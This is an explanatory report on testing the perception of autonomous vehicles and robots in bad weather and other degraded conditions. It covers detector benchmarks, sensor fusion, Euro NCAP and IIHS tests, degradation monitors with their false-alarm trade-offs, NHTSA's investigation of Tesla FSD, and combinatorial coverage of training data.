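The overall ranking, averaged over seven conditions, has Faster R-CNN far ahead at 71.9%, followed by YOLOv11s at 43.5%, YOLOv5s at 43.0% and Detectron2 at 39.6%. The two YOLO models belong to a family built for speed, while Faster R-CNN works in two stages and is slower. For the YOLO models, the conditions rank like this:

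| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Excess brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

The newer model is slightly better in five conditions and worse in snow and shadow. Faster R-CNN reached 98.8% in darkness, and excess brightness never made it fail.

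The order of the conditions reflects the filters as much as the detectors. In snow, the confidence of all four models dropped sharply at the first step, then recovered as the simulated snow got heavier. Real snowfall would be unlikely to do that, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the filter. The rain filter has similar jumps at about 40% and 60% strength. Filter strengths, like the severities of other pixel edits, have no physical unit.

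The result for darkness is the most misleading. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the models can operate effectively at night, but their filter only darkens a finished photograph and doesn't add the noise and blur that a camera produces at night. Tests with cameras in real darkness, described below, suggest the opposite.

The sample is also small, with 60 dashcam pictures and 40 from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. Only the best-recognised object in each picture counts, so a detector could lose a distant cyclist in light fog without recording a failure, as long as it still found the lorry in front. The gap between Faster R-CNN and the rest is big enough to take seriously, but the half-point gap between the two YOLO models is not.

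The same method can show whether training on simulated weather helps. Pettersen and Zhu applied it to four detectors that a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University uses to find cones on a track. Training on simulated bad conditions raised the overall score from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the score in sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. Further rounds of training did not raise the overall score. In snow, the original model scored 72.4% and the best retrained model scored 69.7%.

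### A stop sign that has to be seen in time

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, tests whether detectors recognize a stop sign early enough for a car to stop, which can't be judged from a percentage of filter strength. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) process its camera images. Their average confidence that there is a stop sign has to reach 0.75 before the car gets within its stopping distance, and stay at least that high.

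The stopping distance adds the distance the car covers while reacting to the distance it needs to brake. At speed s in km/h, with reaction time r in seconds and tyre friction f:

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

With a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the stopping distance is about 26 metres: 13.4 metres before braking starts and 12.4 metres of braking. The study uses 25.55 metres.

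The first round varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, each at three levels, and combined them with four levels of obstruction of the sign, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstacles, including bushes, graffiti and altered signs. In many scenarios the detectors recognised the sign in good time. Among the weather settings, dense fog and a low sun affected recognition most. The lowest sun position was ten degrees below the horizon in the first round and lower still in the second, so "low sun" here includes night.

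Vassilev and colleagues describe some of the worst scenarios in detail:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Confidence reaches 0.75 and holds at about |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Night, heavy rain, same ambulance | near 0 | 12.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, cloud, moderate rain and fog, same ambulance | near 0 | 11–12 m |
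| Clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Low sun, dense fog, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the ambulance scenes, the obstruction causes most of the delay. The detectors are already much too late on a clear day, and bad weather delays them by only another metre or two, about 0.15 seconds at this speed. With the altered sign, fog and low sun have a much larger effect, cutting the confidence from 0.40 to 0.02 at the point where the car has to brake.

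The test is too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that the car would need almost 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but they use the dry-road distance of 26 metres in every scenario. A detector that passes in simulated heavy rain could still make its detection far too late for the car to stop on a wet road.

The ranking of weather factors has a weakness too, because it rests largely on how much the confidence values vary between detectors. That variation is high when some detectors find the sign and others miss it, but it falls to zero when all of them miss it. On a real road, with a person standing partly in front of the sign and the car doing 40 km/h, Vassilev and colleagues found that all five detectors had a confidence of about zero at the stopping distance. In a slower run at 16 km/h, the average confidence was high from 28 metres,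 then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered a few metres later. A planner that relied on these values might release the brake during such a dip.

Those two drives only weakly support the simulation, because neither included bad weather. CARLA's weather is simplified, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real camera's. The study covers only one kind of object and doesn't include lidar or radar. A real car could use those sensors to find the ambulance, but not to read the sign.

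### When a second sensor helps, and when it doesn't

Adding lidar makes a camera system much harder to upset. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, dirty lenses cost the camera-only BEVFusion 14.7 points of mAP but the combined version only 2.8, from 68.5 to 65.7. (They simulated the dirt by blurring patches of the image. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* had already shown this kind of split in 2020: *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) found that most detectors coped with scratches and dirt on the lens but not with strong blur or large changes in brightness.)

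Losing lidar data hurts the combined version more. With clean cameras, deleting lidar points at random had these effects:

| Lidar points deleted | Lidar only (mAP) | Camera and lidar (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The decline is slow at first because a nearby car reflects many points and stays recognisable when half of them disappear. Real fog makes distant objects harder to recognise than this test does, because fog removes the far points first, whereas random deletion thins the whole scan evenly.

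Kumar and colleagues never damaged both sensors at once, but Ding and colleagues did. For BEVFusion, with a clean score of 68.5, the losses under heavy corruption were:

| Simulated condition | Lidar only affected | Camera only affected | Sum of the two losses | Both affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | −5.2 | −2.6 | −7.8 | −9.6 |
| Snow | −3.7 | −5.5 | −9.2 | −12.1 |
| Motion blur | −10.9 | −4.3 | −15.2 | −17.7 |

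In all three conditions, the combined loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses. When fog affects only the camera, the score hardly changes because the lidar still finds many of the objects the camera misses. The lidar can't compensate in this way when fog affects both sensors.

A second sensor adds less protection if it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of pedestrians in fog (again, an invented figure). If the misses were independent, both would miss a pedestrian only 4% of the time. But fog weakens light from distant objects more, and this affects both sensors, so a pedestrian at 60 metres who fades from the camera image probably also drops out of the lidar scan. In the worst case, both sensors miss exactly the same people, and the combined system still misses 20%. Radar is a better second sensor in fog, because fog barely weakens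 its signal and its misses have other causes.

The simulation may understate the problem. Ding and colleagues matched the fog for the two sensors by severity label ("heavy") rather than by visibility in metres. Another combined detector, *MambaFusion* (2026), also had difficulty with snow. It beat a rival system, RoboFusion, in simulated rain but trailed it by 1.9 points in snow, which degrades the camera and the lidar at the same time.

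A damaged sensor can also make a combined system perform worse than the healthy sensor would alone. When Ding and colleagues reduced the lidar from 32 laser beams to one and left all six cameras untouched, BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 11.3. The camera-only version that Kumar and colleagues tested scores 35.6 with no lidar at all. These results come from two papers and two trained networks, but both papers report the same clean score for the combined version, and the gap is very large. The combined network apparently keeps relying on the lidar when it delivers almost nothing, because the lidar was always good in its training data. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) described the same dependence in an older detector.

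Researchers are trying to reduce these losses. Ding and colleagues separate the information both sensors provide from the information only one provides, and weight each sensor according to its condition. Their network scores 22.8 with a single beam, twice BEVFusion's score but still less than cameras alone. In fog on both sensors, it scores 63.9 instead of 58.9. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to BEVFusion for cases where one sensor's data are missing or corrupted, and reports large gains.

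Such gains are hard to compare between papers because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out, benchmarks differ in how corruptions are made, how severe they are and how results are scored. Comparisons within one paper are safer, and they show that detectors with similar scores on clean data can differ widely in bad conditions. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the combined detector FUTR3D scores 67.4 on clean data, barely less than BEVFusion. With heavy snow on both sensors, it scores 32.5, while BEVFusion scores 56.4.

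### Real sensors on a test track

Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, has made robustness part of its 2026 rating. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, the aim is to reward systems that work consistently in realistic conditions, not just idealised ones. The rating starts from standard scenarios with exactly controlled speeds and positions. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and testers check a random selection of the predictions.

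"Robustness layers" then vary those scenarios. Some layers test perception, with darkness of 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlights, roadside clutter, unusual-looking vehicles, or rain, fog, dirt and ice. Others test the car's decisions, for example by changing the target's speed or heading slightly, or letting a person drive in place of a robot. The results matter to manufacturers because frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

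In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a production-grade camera and a long-range radar to a saloon car, had robots drive it towards targets, and compared each detection with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. They recorded how often each sensor detected the target at each distance, and the errors in its measurements of the target's position and speed.

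Night affected the camera most. The camera detected targets much less often and measured their distance and speed less accurately. A change in the target's heading also made the camera miss more targets beyond 100 metres. Hardly any layer affected the radar, which doesn't need visible light. These results are much better evidence about darkness than tests on photographs darkened with a filter, though they cover only one camera model.

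Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by tuning the control logic, without buying better sensors, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. They left out rain, fog, dirt and ice because Euro NCAP assesses those conditions with data from public roads, and they expect weather to have a significant effect. Tuning the control logic also can't make a car brake for a pedestrian whom neither sensor has detected.

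### What an average hides

nuScenes scores ten classes of object, and mAP gives each the same weight. Imagine a detector that scores 68.5 on every class in clear weather. In fog it stops detecting pedestrians altogether, while the other nine classes stay exactly as they were. Its mAP falls to 61.7 and its resilience rate is 90%, which looks respectable. BEVFusion really lost 9.6 points in heavy fog on both sensors. That doesn't mean it lost a whole class, but the loss is big enough to contain one.

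The average also doesn't show how far away an object is when the system first detects it. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, lidar with 90% of its points deleted missed an object and found it only five samples later, when it was closer. nuScenes has two samples per second, so the delay was 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time.

mAP also covers every confidence threshold, while a car on the road has to use one. If fog lowers the confidence for a real pedestrian from 0.8 to 0.4 and lowers everything else in proportion, mAP hardly changes, but a car that ignores anything below 0.5 no longer reacts to the pedestrian. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that studies of bad weather usually report average precision and not the result at the threshold a system would use. Real test sets are often too small for a reliable breakdown anyway. One of them,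 Foggy Driving, has 101 images.

Averages over real crashes have the same problem. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. However, the effect is negligible on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

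A car can score well on a separate night-time test and still fail completely in other night-time conditions. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers (Carrier Management, 2025). In the night-time version of that test, the Subaru Forester had earned the top rating, "superior", and the Honda CR-V had earned "advanced". IIHS then tested 2023 models of both cars and a Mazda CX-5 with the dummy in black, white, black with reflective strips, or a reflective jacket, and under different street lighting. The cars approached at 40 km/h, according to Top Gear Philippines.

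Motor1's *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (2025) reports that cars repeatedly hit the dummies in reflective clothing. CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems* reports that the Forester stopped in every trial except one, when the dummy wore reflective strips under weak street lighting, and that even then the car slowed by more than 80%. Nearly all the collisions must therefore have involved the Honda and the Mazda.

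Three models are too few to show how common the problem is. The trials also tested whole cars, so they don't show whether a car failed to brake because its sensors missed the dummy or because its software dismissed what the sensors detected. They do show that the Honda's good night-time rating didn't carry over to people dressed like road workers, whose clothing is meant to make them easier to see.

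## Does the system notice when it can no longer see?

When fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, the planner receives the same object list as on an empty road. Degradation detection is supposed to identify when the sensors no longer give a usable view and trigger a warning or a safe response, such as slowing down.

A warning gives a person the chance to act. A supervising driver can brake, and a robot operator can move a glass before the arm reaches it. A driverless car has no supervising driver, so the warning has to trigger the safe response directly.

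Silent failure is especially bad when the system usually works well. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains that drivers become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, which researchers call automation complacency. A silent failure may also leave no trace in the logs unless it ends in a crash, so the maker can't count how often it happens.

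### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check the image itself for blockage and bad exposure. They measure the share of pixels at maximum brightness and the amount of fine detail, and check whether a patch stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. A white lorry filling the frame can set off a false alarm because it is bright and has little detail.

Small patches of glare cause the opposite error. In a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 metres away covers about 57 × 17 pixels, or one pixel in 2,200. Glare can erase that pedestrian without triggering a monitor set to 5% saturated pixels. Automatic exposure can also keep a dark scene's image bright enough to pass a brightness check, as it most likely did in Cowling's robot experiment. A frozen camera that keeps delivering its last good frame passes both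 checks, though comparing its images with the wheel speed would reveal the fault.

A second kind of monitor compares sensors. If the radar detects an object 60 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison fails when the same condition affects both sensors. For example, if fog hides a car from both the camera and the lidar, neither detects it and the monitor finds no disagreement. Radar ghosts, which are false detections, can cause disagreement even in clear weather. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but the same fog affects all of them.

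Measures of model uncertainty can fail to flag an object that the system has missed. One common method trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their answers differ. If five networks give a stop sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the monitor can raise an alarm. If all five miss the sign, as happened in the road test by Vassilev and colleagues, they agree and the monitor raises no alarm. Networks trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. A single detector's confidence scores have a related gap. They cover only the objects the detector reports, so a missed pedestrian has no box and no score.

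The remaining approach asks whether the input resembles the training data at all. A network compresses each image into a list of numbers z, its features. The monitor stores the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the training images' features, and calculates how far a new image lies from them:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance counts an image's deviation from the training images as large if those images hardly varied in that direction. The tester sets a threshold distance that, say, 99% of ordinary images stay below. The monitor is meant to detect at run time that the system has crossed the distribution boundary, where inputs stop resembling the training data closely enough for the system to keep performing well.

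A monitor that measures how unfamiliar an image is does not directly measure whether the detector will fail on it. It may flag a lorry painted with a huge photograph of fruit, even though the detector handles the lorry easily. It may also miss fog that hides a cyclist, because foggy images can lie close to the training data. Training on foggy images makes this worse, since the monitor then treats fog as normal even if the detector still performs worse in fog than in clear air. The features the monitor uses can also lack the information it needs, because a network that has learned to recognise cars in any weather may have discarded the information that would show the weather is bad.

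### When a robot arm should stop

A robot arm can fail even with a clear view, for instance by closing its gripper just beside the cup, so its monitor needs to check the movements as well as the images. Many robot policies can generate several candidate movements from one image. If some candidates go left of a bottle and others go right, their spread is a warning sign, although it may only mean that both routes are fine. It is more worrying when all the candidates would grasp empty air, because then the spread gives no sign of the failure.

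Testers then have to choose how much spread should stop the arm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs alone. Testers record the highest spread score in each of n successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 50 runs and α = 0.05, that is the 49th score. A new successful run under the same conditions then has a probability of at most α, here 5%, of exceeding the threshold.

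That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also stops holding when the robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, which is when the owner would most want a monitor. Evaluations should score timing separately, because a simple tally of failed runs counts an alarm as a correct detection even if it comes after the cup has hit the floor, too late to help.

### Most alarms can be wrong even when the monitor is good

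Why not set every monitor to be very sensitive? Because bad conditions are rare. Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 is degraded, and a monitor catches 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not degraded | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or 8.7%. In general, with q as the share of degraded minutes, s as the share of those the monitor catches, and f as the false-alarm rate:

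share of alarms that are right = q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·f)

Someone who drives an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and one correct alarm about every two and a half weeks. Many people would learn to ignore the alert. Catching every degraded minute would raise the share of correct alarms to only 9.1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

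The same monitor can look excellent in a test where half the minutes are degraded, because 99% of its alarms are then right. Any report on a monitor should therefore give s and f separately, along with the share of minutes the tester expects to be degraded in real use.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several positive checks in a row. But the checks aren't independent, because the white lorry that caused the first false positive is still there half a second later. Three false positives in a row are therefore more likely than the one in a million expected from independent checks with a 1% false positive rate. Waiting also delays the alarm. With a check every half second, the third comes one second after the first, and a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres in that time.

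A better option is for the system to match its response to how certain it is. Slowing down unnecessarily loses a few seconds, so the system can slow down on weak evidence and save the loud alarm for strong evidence. It shouldn't brake hard on weak evidence, because that can cause a rear-end collision.

In the example, someone who drives an hour a day has about one minute a year when sensing is degraded and the system doesn't notice. That looks negligible to the driver, but it looks large to a regulator because a fleet of a million such cars has about 3,000 of these minutes every day. Most pass without harm because nothing is in the way.

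### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a defect investigation (PE24031) into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when it can no longer see. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires human supervision.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury. Krisher's *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports that the pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

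At that stage, the alleged problem was that the system's engineering controls failed "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then, the count had risen to nine crashes, one fatal, and the agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

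NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) now defines the allegation more specifically, as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, in reduced roadway visibility, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The alleged defect is in this monitoring system, so showing that the cameras lose sight of the road in fog would not be enough to establish it.

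NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened in much the same way. Affecting a crash also doesn't necessarily mean preventing it. When the agency upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

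Tesla has also announced changes to the cameras' software. On an April 2025 earnings call, it claimed that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage. The name suggests that the network reads raw sensor values instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail that image processing discards, but not from saturated pixels, and it wouldn't do much about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. Release notes from December 2024 mention better camera cleaning and handling of blocked views, and the agency has asked for details of both changes.

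Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive itself and drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. A driver doesn't need an alert to know that the car is in thick fog, but can't see how far the fog has shrunk the software's detection range. An alert matters more in glare, which can blind a camera without blinding a driver in sunglasses. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

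The letter also contrasts Tesla's position with its advertising. It quotes fifteen public examples, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes this claim has less reason to take over in fog.

Several of the requests concern the balance between missed and false alarms. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. Tesla may have wanted fewer nuisance alarms, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss. The agency wants the counts of correct and false alarms, and of correct and missed non-alarms, for two versions of Tesla's vision failsafe. It also asks whether Tesla changed the alarm thresholds because of photon counting, and what it gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. The alarm counts would be far more useful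 for judging the monitor than the nine crashes are. A crash count leaves out every occasion on which the alert came in time and the driver took over, so it can't be used to calculate the share of degraded situations that the monitor catches. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the crash count may be too low.

The public may never see Tesla's answers. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of one earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026, it requested the same for marked data on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). The July letter set a deadline of August 12 for its 24 requests. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026), but the August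 deadline still applied to the requests about alert timing and alarm counts.

By early December 2026 the agency had not announced a defect finding, a recall or the closure of this case, so the allegation remained unconfirmed. Tesla kept changing the system in the meantime. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints November release notes in which Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather and, by its own figure, a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. If drivers look away more often, clear and early warnings matter more.

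### How to time a warning

The July letter asks Tesla for four time intervals for each condition that makes FSD hand over control. Testers can use them as a protocol for any supervised system:

| Interval | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction to recognition | Fog, glare or dust comes into view | The monitor marks the view as degraded | Controlled obstruction and system log |
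| Recognition to decision | The monitor marks the view as degraded | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage | System log |
| Detection to alert | The monitor first detects the condition | The alert appears or sounds | System log and a recording of the cabin |
| Alert to disengagement | The alert appears or sounds | The system gives up control | Cabin recording and control signals |

The decision and the alert both follow recognition and may overlap, so adding all four intervals can count the same seconds twice. The time from visible obstruction to alert is the first interval plus the third. An outside tester can measure that total with a stopwatch and a camera, but needs the maker's logs to tell whether an alert was late because the system was slow to recognise the fog or because it recognised the fog and delayed the warning.

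In this example, which uses invented times, a car travelling at 100 km/h is 200 metres from a stationary lorry when a fog bank comes into view. The monitor needs 3 seconds to recognise the fog, the alert follows 0.5 seconds later, and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking. By then the car has covered 167 metres. It needs another 53 metres to stop on dry asphalt, so it hits the lorry at about 61 km/h. If the monitor recognised the fog in 1 second, the car would stop 36 metres short of the lorry.

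On wet asphalt, braking alone takes 160 metres at the friction coefficient of 0.25 that Vassilev and colleagues used, so even the faster alert comes too late. The car would have to start slowing down as soon as it recognised the fog, without waiting for the driver. NHTSA also asks for a description of any braking, deceleration or steering at or before disengagement. The interval between alert and disengagement should be at least as long as a distracted driver needs to take over, or the car will travel for a while with nobody in control.

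Testers need to decide before the run when the clock will start. Gradually thickening fog has no obvious starting point, so they could start timing when a separate instrument shows that visibility has fallen below a chosen distance. They should vary the severity and the speed, and place a target beyond the obstruction in some runs, since an alert that comes in time on an empty track may come too late if there is a lorry on it.

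A run in which the monitor never recognises the obstruction has no recognition time, so an average that excludes such runs leaves out the worst failures. For example, a monitor that takes 1 second in six runs out of ten and never reacts in the other four would have an average recognition time of 1 second. The share of runs with an alert early enough for the system to stop, at most 60% here, is a much better main figure to report.

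The protocol also needs clear-weather runs, including tunnels, snow-covered fields and white lorries. These take longer than the degraded runs. If the monitor gives a timely alert in 59 independent degraded runs out of 59, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it does so at least 95% of the time in those conditions. To show with the same confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than one clear minute in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 independent clear minutes, or 50 hours, with no false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were exactly one clear minute in 1,000, and one minute in 1,000 were degraded, about half the alarms would still be false.

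## Where does the training distribution end, and how is the edge found?

"The edge" can mean the point where a system's training data become sparse, where the maker's operational design domain (ODD) ends, or where performance collapses. These points often differ, so a tester who has found one still has to look for the others.

### Three edges that rarely coincide

A car maker may have thousands of hours of footage with a low sun, so glare is well within its training data. The detector still misses a pedestrian whose pixels are saturated, and more footage of the same kind won't change that. Conversely, a detector trained without any examples of horse-drawn carriages may still mark one as a large obstacle, and the car brakes as it should.

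Direct measurements of the mismatch between sparse data and poor performance in driving are hard to find. The nearest evidence is *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of classical machine-learning algorithms on an open dataset. It found that skewed data could make performance better or worse, and that adding more data did not always cure the effect. This shows that sparse data and poor performance can occur separately, but not how often they do in a neural network that drives.

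The ODD can include conditions that the training data doesn't cover, as in the earlier example of light snow. It can also leave out conditions that are in the data, for example when a maker excludes night driving for legal reasons even though half the recordings were made at night.

A system can also fail inside its ODD or work outside it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested the open autopilot LGSVL at an ordinary intersection with traffic lights, which any maker of a city car would include in the ODD. The autopilot failed on safety from all four starting states they tried. Conversely, a car specified for dry roads may cope well with drizzle.

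### Counting pairs of conditions

The edge of the data is the easiest of the three to find, because a tester can look for it without running the system. Suppose a team describes every recording by five factors: 4 light levels, 5 kinds of weather, 4 road types, 3 sensor states and 6 classes of object. That makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 combinations, probably more than the team can record properly.

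There are far fewer pairs of values. Light and weather form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, light and road type form 4 × 4 = 16, and so on. All ten such products add up to 191 pairs.

If each recording has one value per factor, it contains ten pairs of values. Six recordings can include every value on the list, so a summary by factor would show no gaps, but they contain at most 60 of the 191 pairs. The team needs at least 30 recordings to cover all 191, because weather and object class alone form 30 pairs and each recording contains only one of those.

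Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft white paper from NIST, work through a smaller case with four on/off settings, a to d, and four tests:

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is on in some test and off in another, but the tests cover only 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. The worst gap is between b and c, which always have the same value. In a driving dataset, b could be snow and c a cloudy sky. Kuhn and colleagues give this example, describing a small simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. The missing pair matters because sunlit snow can dazzle a camera.

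Engineers who choose tests by experience leave such gaps too. Kuhn and colleagues cite an analysis of hand-written tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation. The tests covered 78.6% of pairs on average, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations. NASA's 7,489 tests for a spacecraft left about 6% of pairs untried, according to CPS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*.

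The argument for testing only pairs of conditions comes from studies of software failures, most of which depended on one or two parameters, and progressively fewer on three or more. This pattern may not hold for neural networks. An ordinary program may contain an explicit condition such as "if it is dark and raining", so one test of that pair can expose a bug. A neural network has no such line of code, and its errors may depend on many small influences at once.

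At least some driving failures occur only when three factors combine. Slides by NIST (2023) describe sensors that missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun. A dataset can contain every pair of these conditions without containing all three together. The five-factor example has 818 three-way combinations, and covering them takes at least 120 recordings.

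### Comparing training with deployment

Full coverage is often less important than whether the training data cover what the system will meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this comparison. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) sets out both definitions:

coverage of D = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

difference of T from S = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

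For a dataset D, Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations it contains (pairs, if t = 2), and Uᵗ is the set of all valid t-way combinations. If S is the training set and T is the data from testing or deployment, then Tᵗ \ Sᵗ is the set of combinations that occur in T but not in S. The share of Tᵗ that falls in this set is 0 when the training set contains every combination in T, and 1 when it contains none of them.

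Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training data contain 150 of the 191 pairs and recordings from a new city contain 120, of which 102 also occur in training. Coverage is 150/191, or 79%. The other 18 pairs from the new city are missing from the training data, so the difference is 18/120, or 0.15. The difference would be larger for a model trained in the new city and sent to the old one, because 48 of the old city's 150 pairs would be missing from its training data, which gives 0.32.

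SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* explains that engineers can use the comparison to pick retraining samples that fill the gap. A red team can use the list of 18 missing pairs to decide where to test first.

Counting combinations has serious limits, however. One frame of snow in sunshine counts as covering that pair, even if the model would need thousands to learn from. The label "rain" can mean drizzle or a downpour. If nobody listed the colour of pedestrians' clothes as a factor, the table will show no gap even when every pedestrian in the data wears dark clothes. The team also has to decide which combinations are possible, and it can easily exclude an unusual one by mistake, such as a dry road in heavy rain, which can occur under a bridge.

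NIST suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. The usual alternative, measuring how much of the program's code the tests execute, doesn't work for neural networks because a typical network does the same arithmetic for every image. Neither method measures how well the system performs, so testers who want to find the edge of its performance have to run it until it fails.

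### Pairs on either side of a failure

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) look for that edge with DeepJanus, a tool that produces pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system handles one and fails on the other. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. If the frontier contains only inputs that the system was never meant to handle, the system passes the quality check.

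They tried it on a simulated car that steers from camera images. DeepJanus changes the shape of the road and leaves the pixels to the simulator, so every test input is at least a road. The search works like this:

1. It starts from 12 random roads on which the car stays in its lane. Ten control points, 25 metres apart, define each road.
2. It copies each road to make a pair and shifts a control point in one copy.
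3. The car drives both roads. Each run gets a score equal to half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre, so the score is negative if the car leaves the lane.
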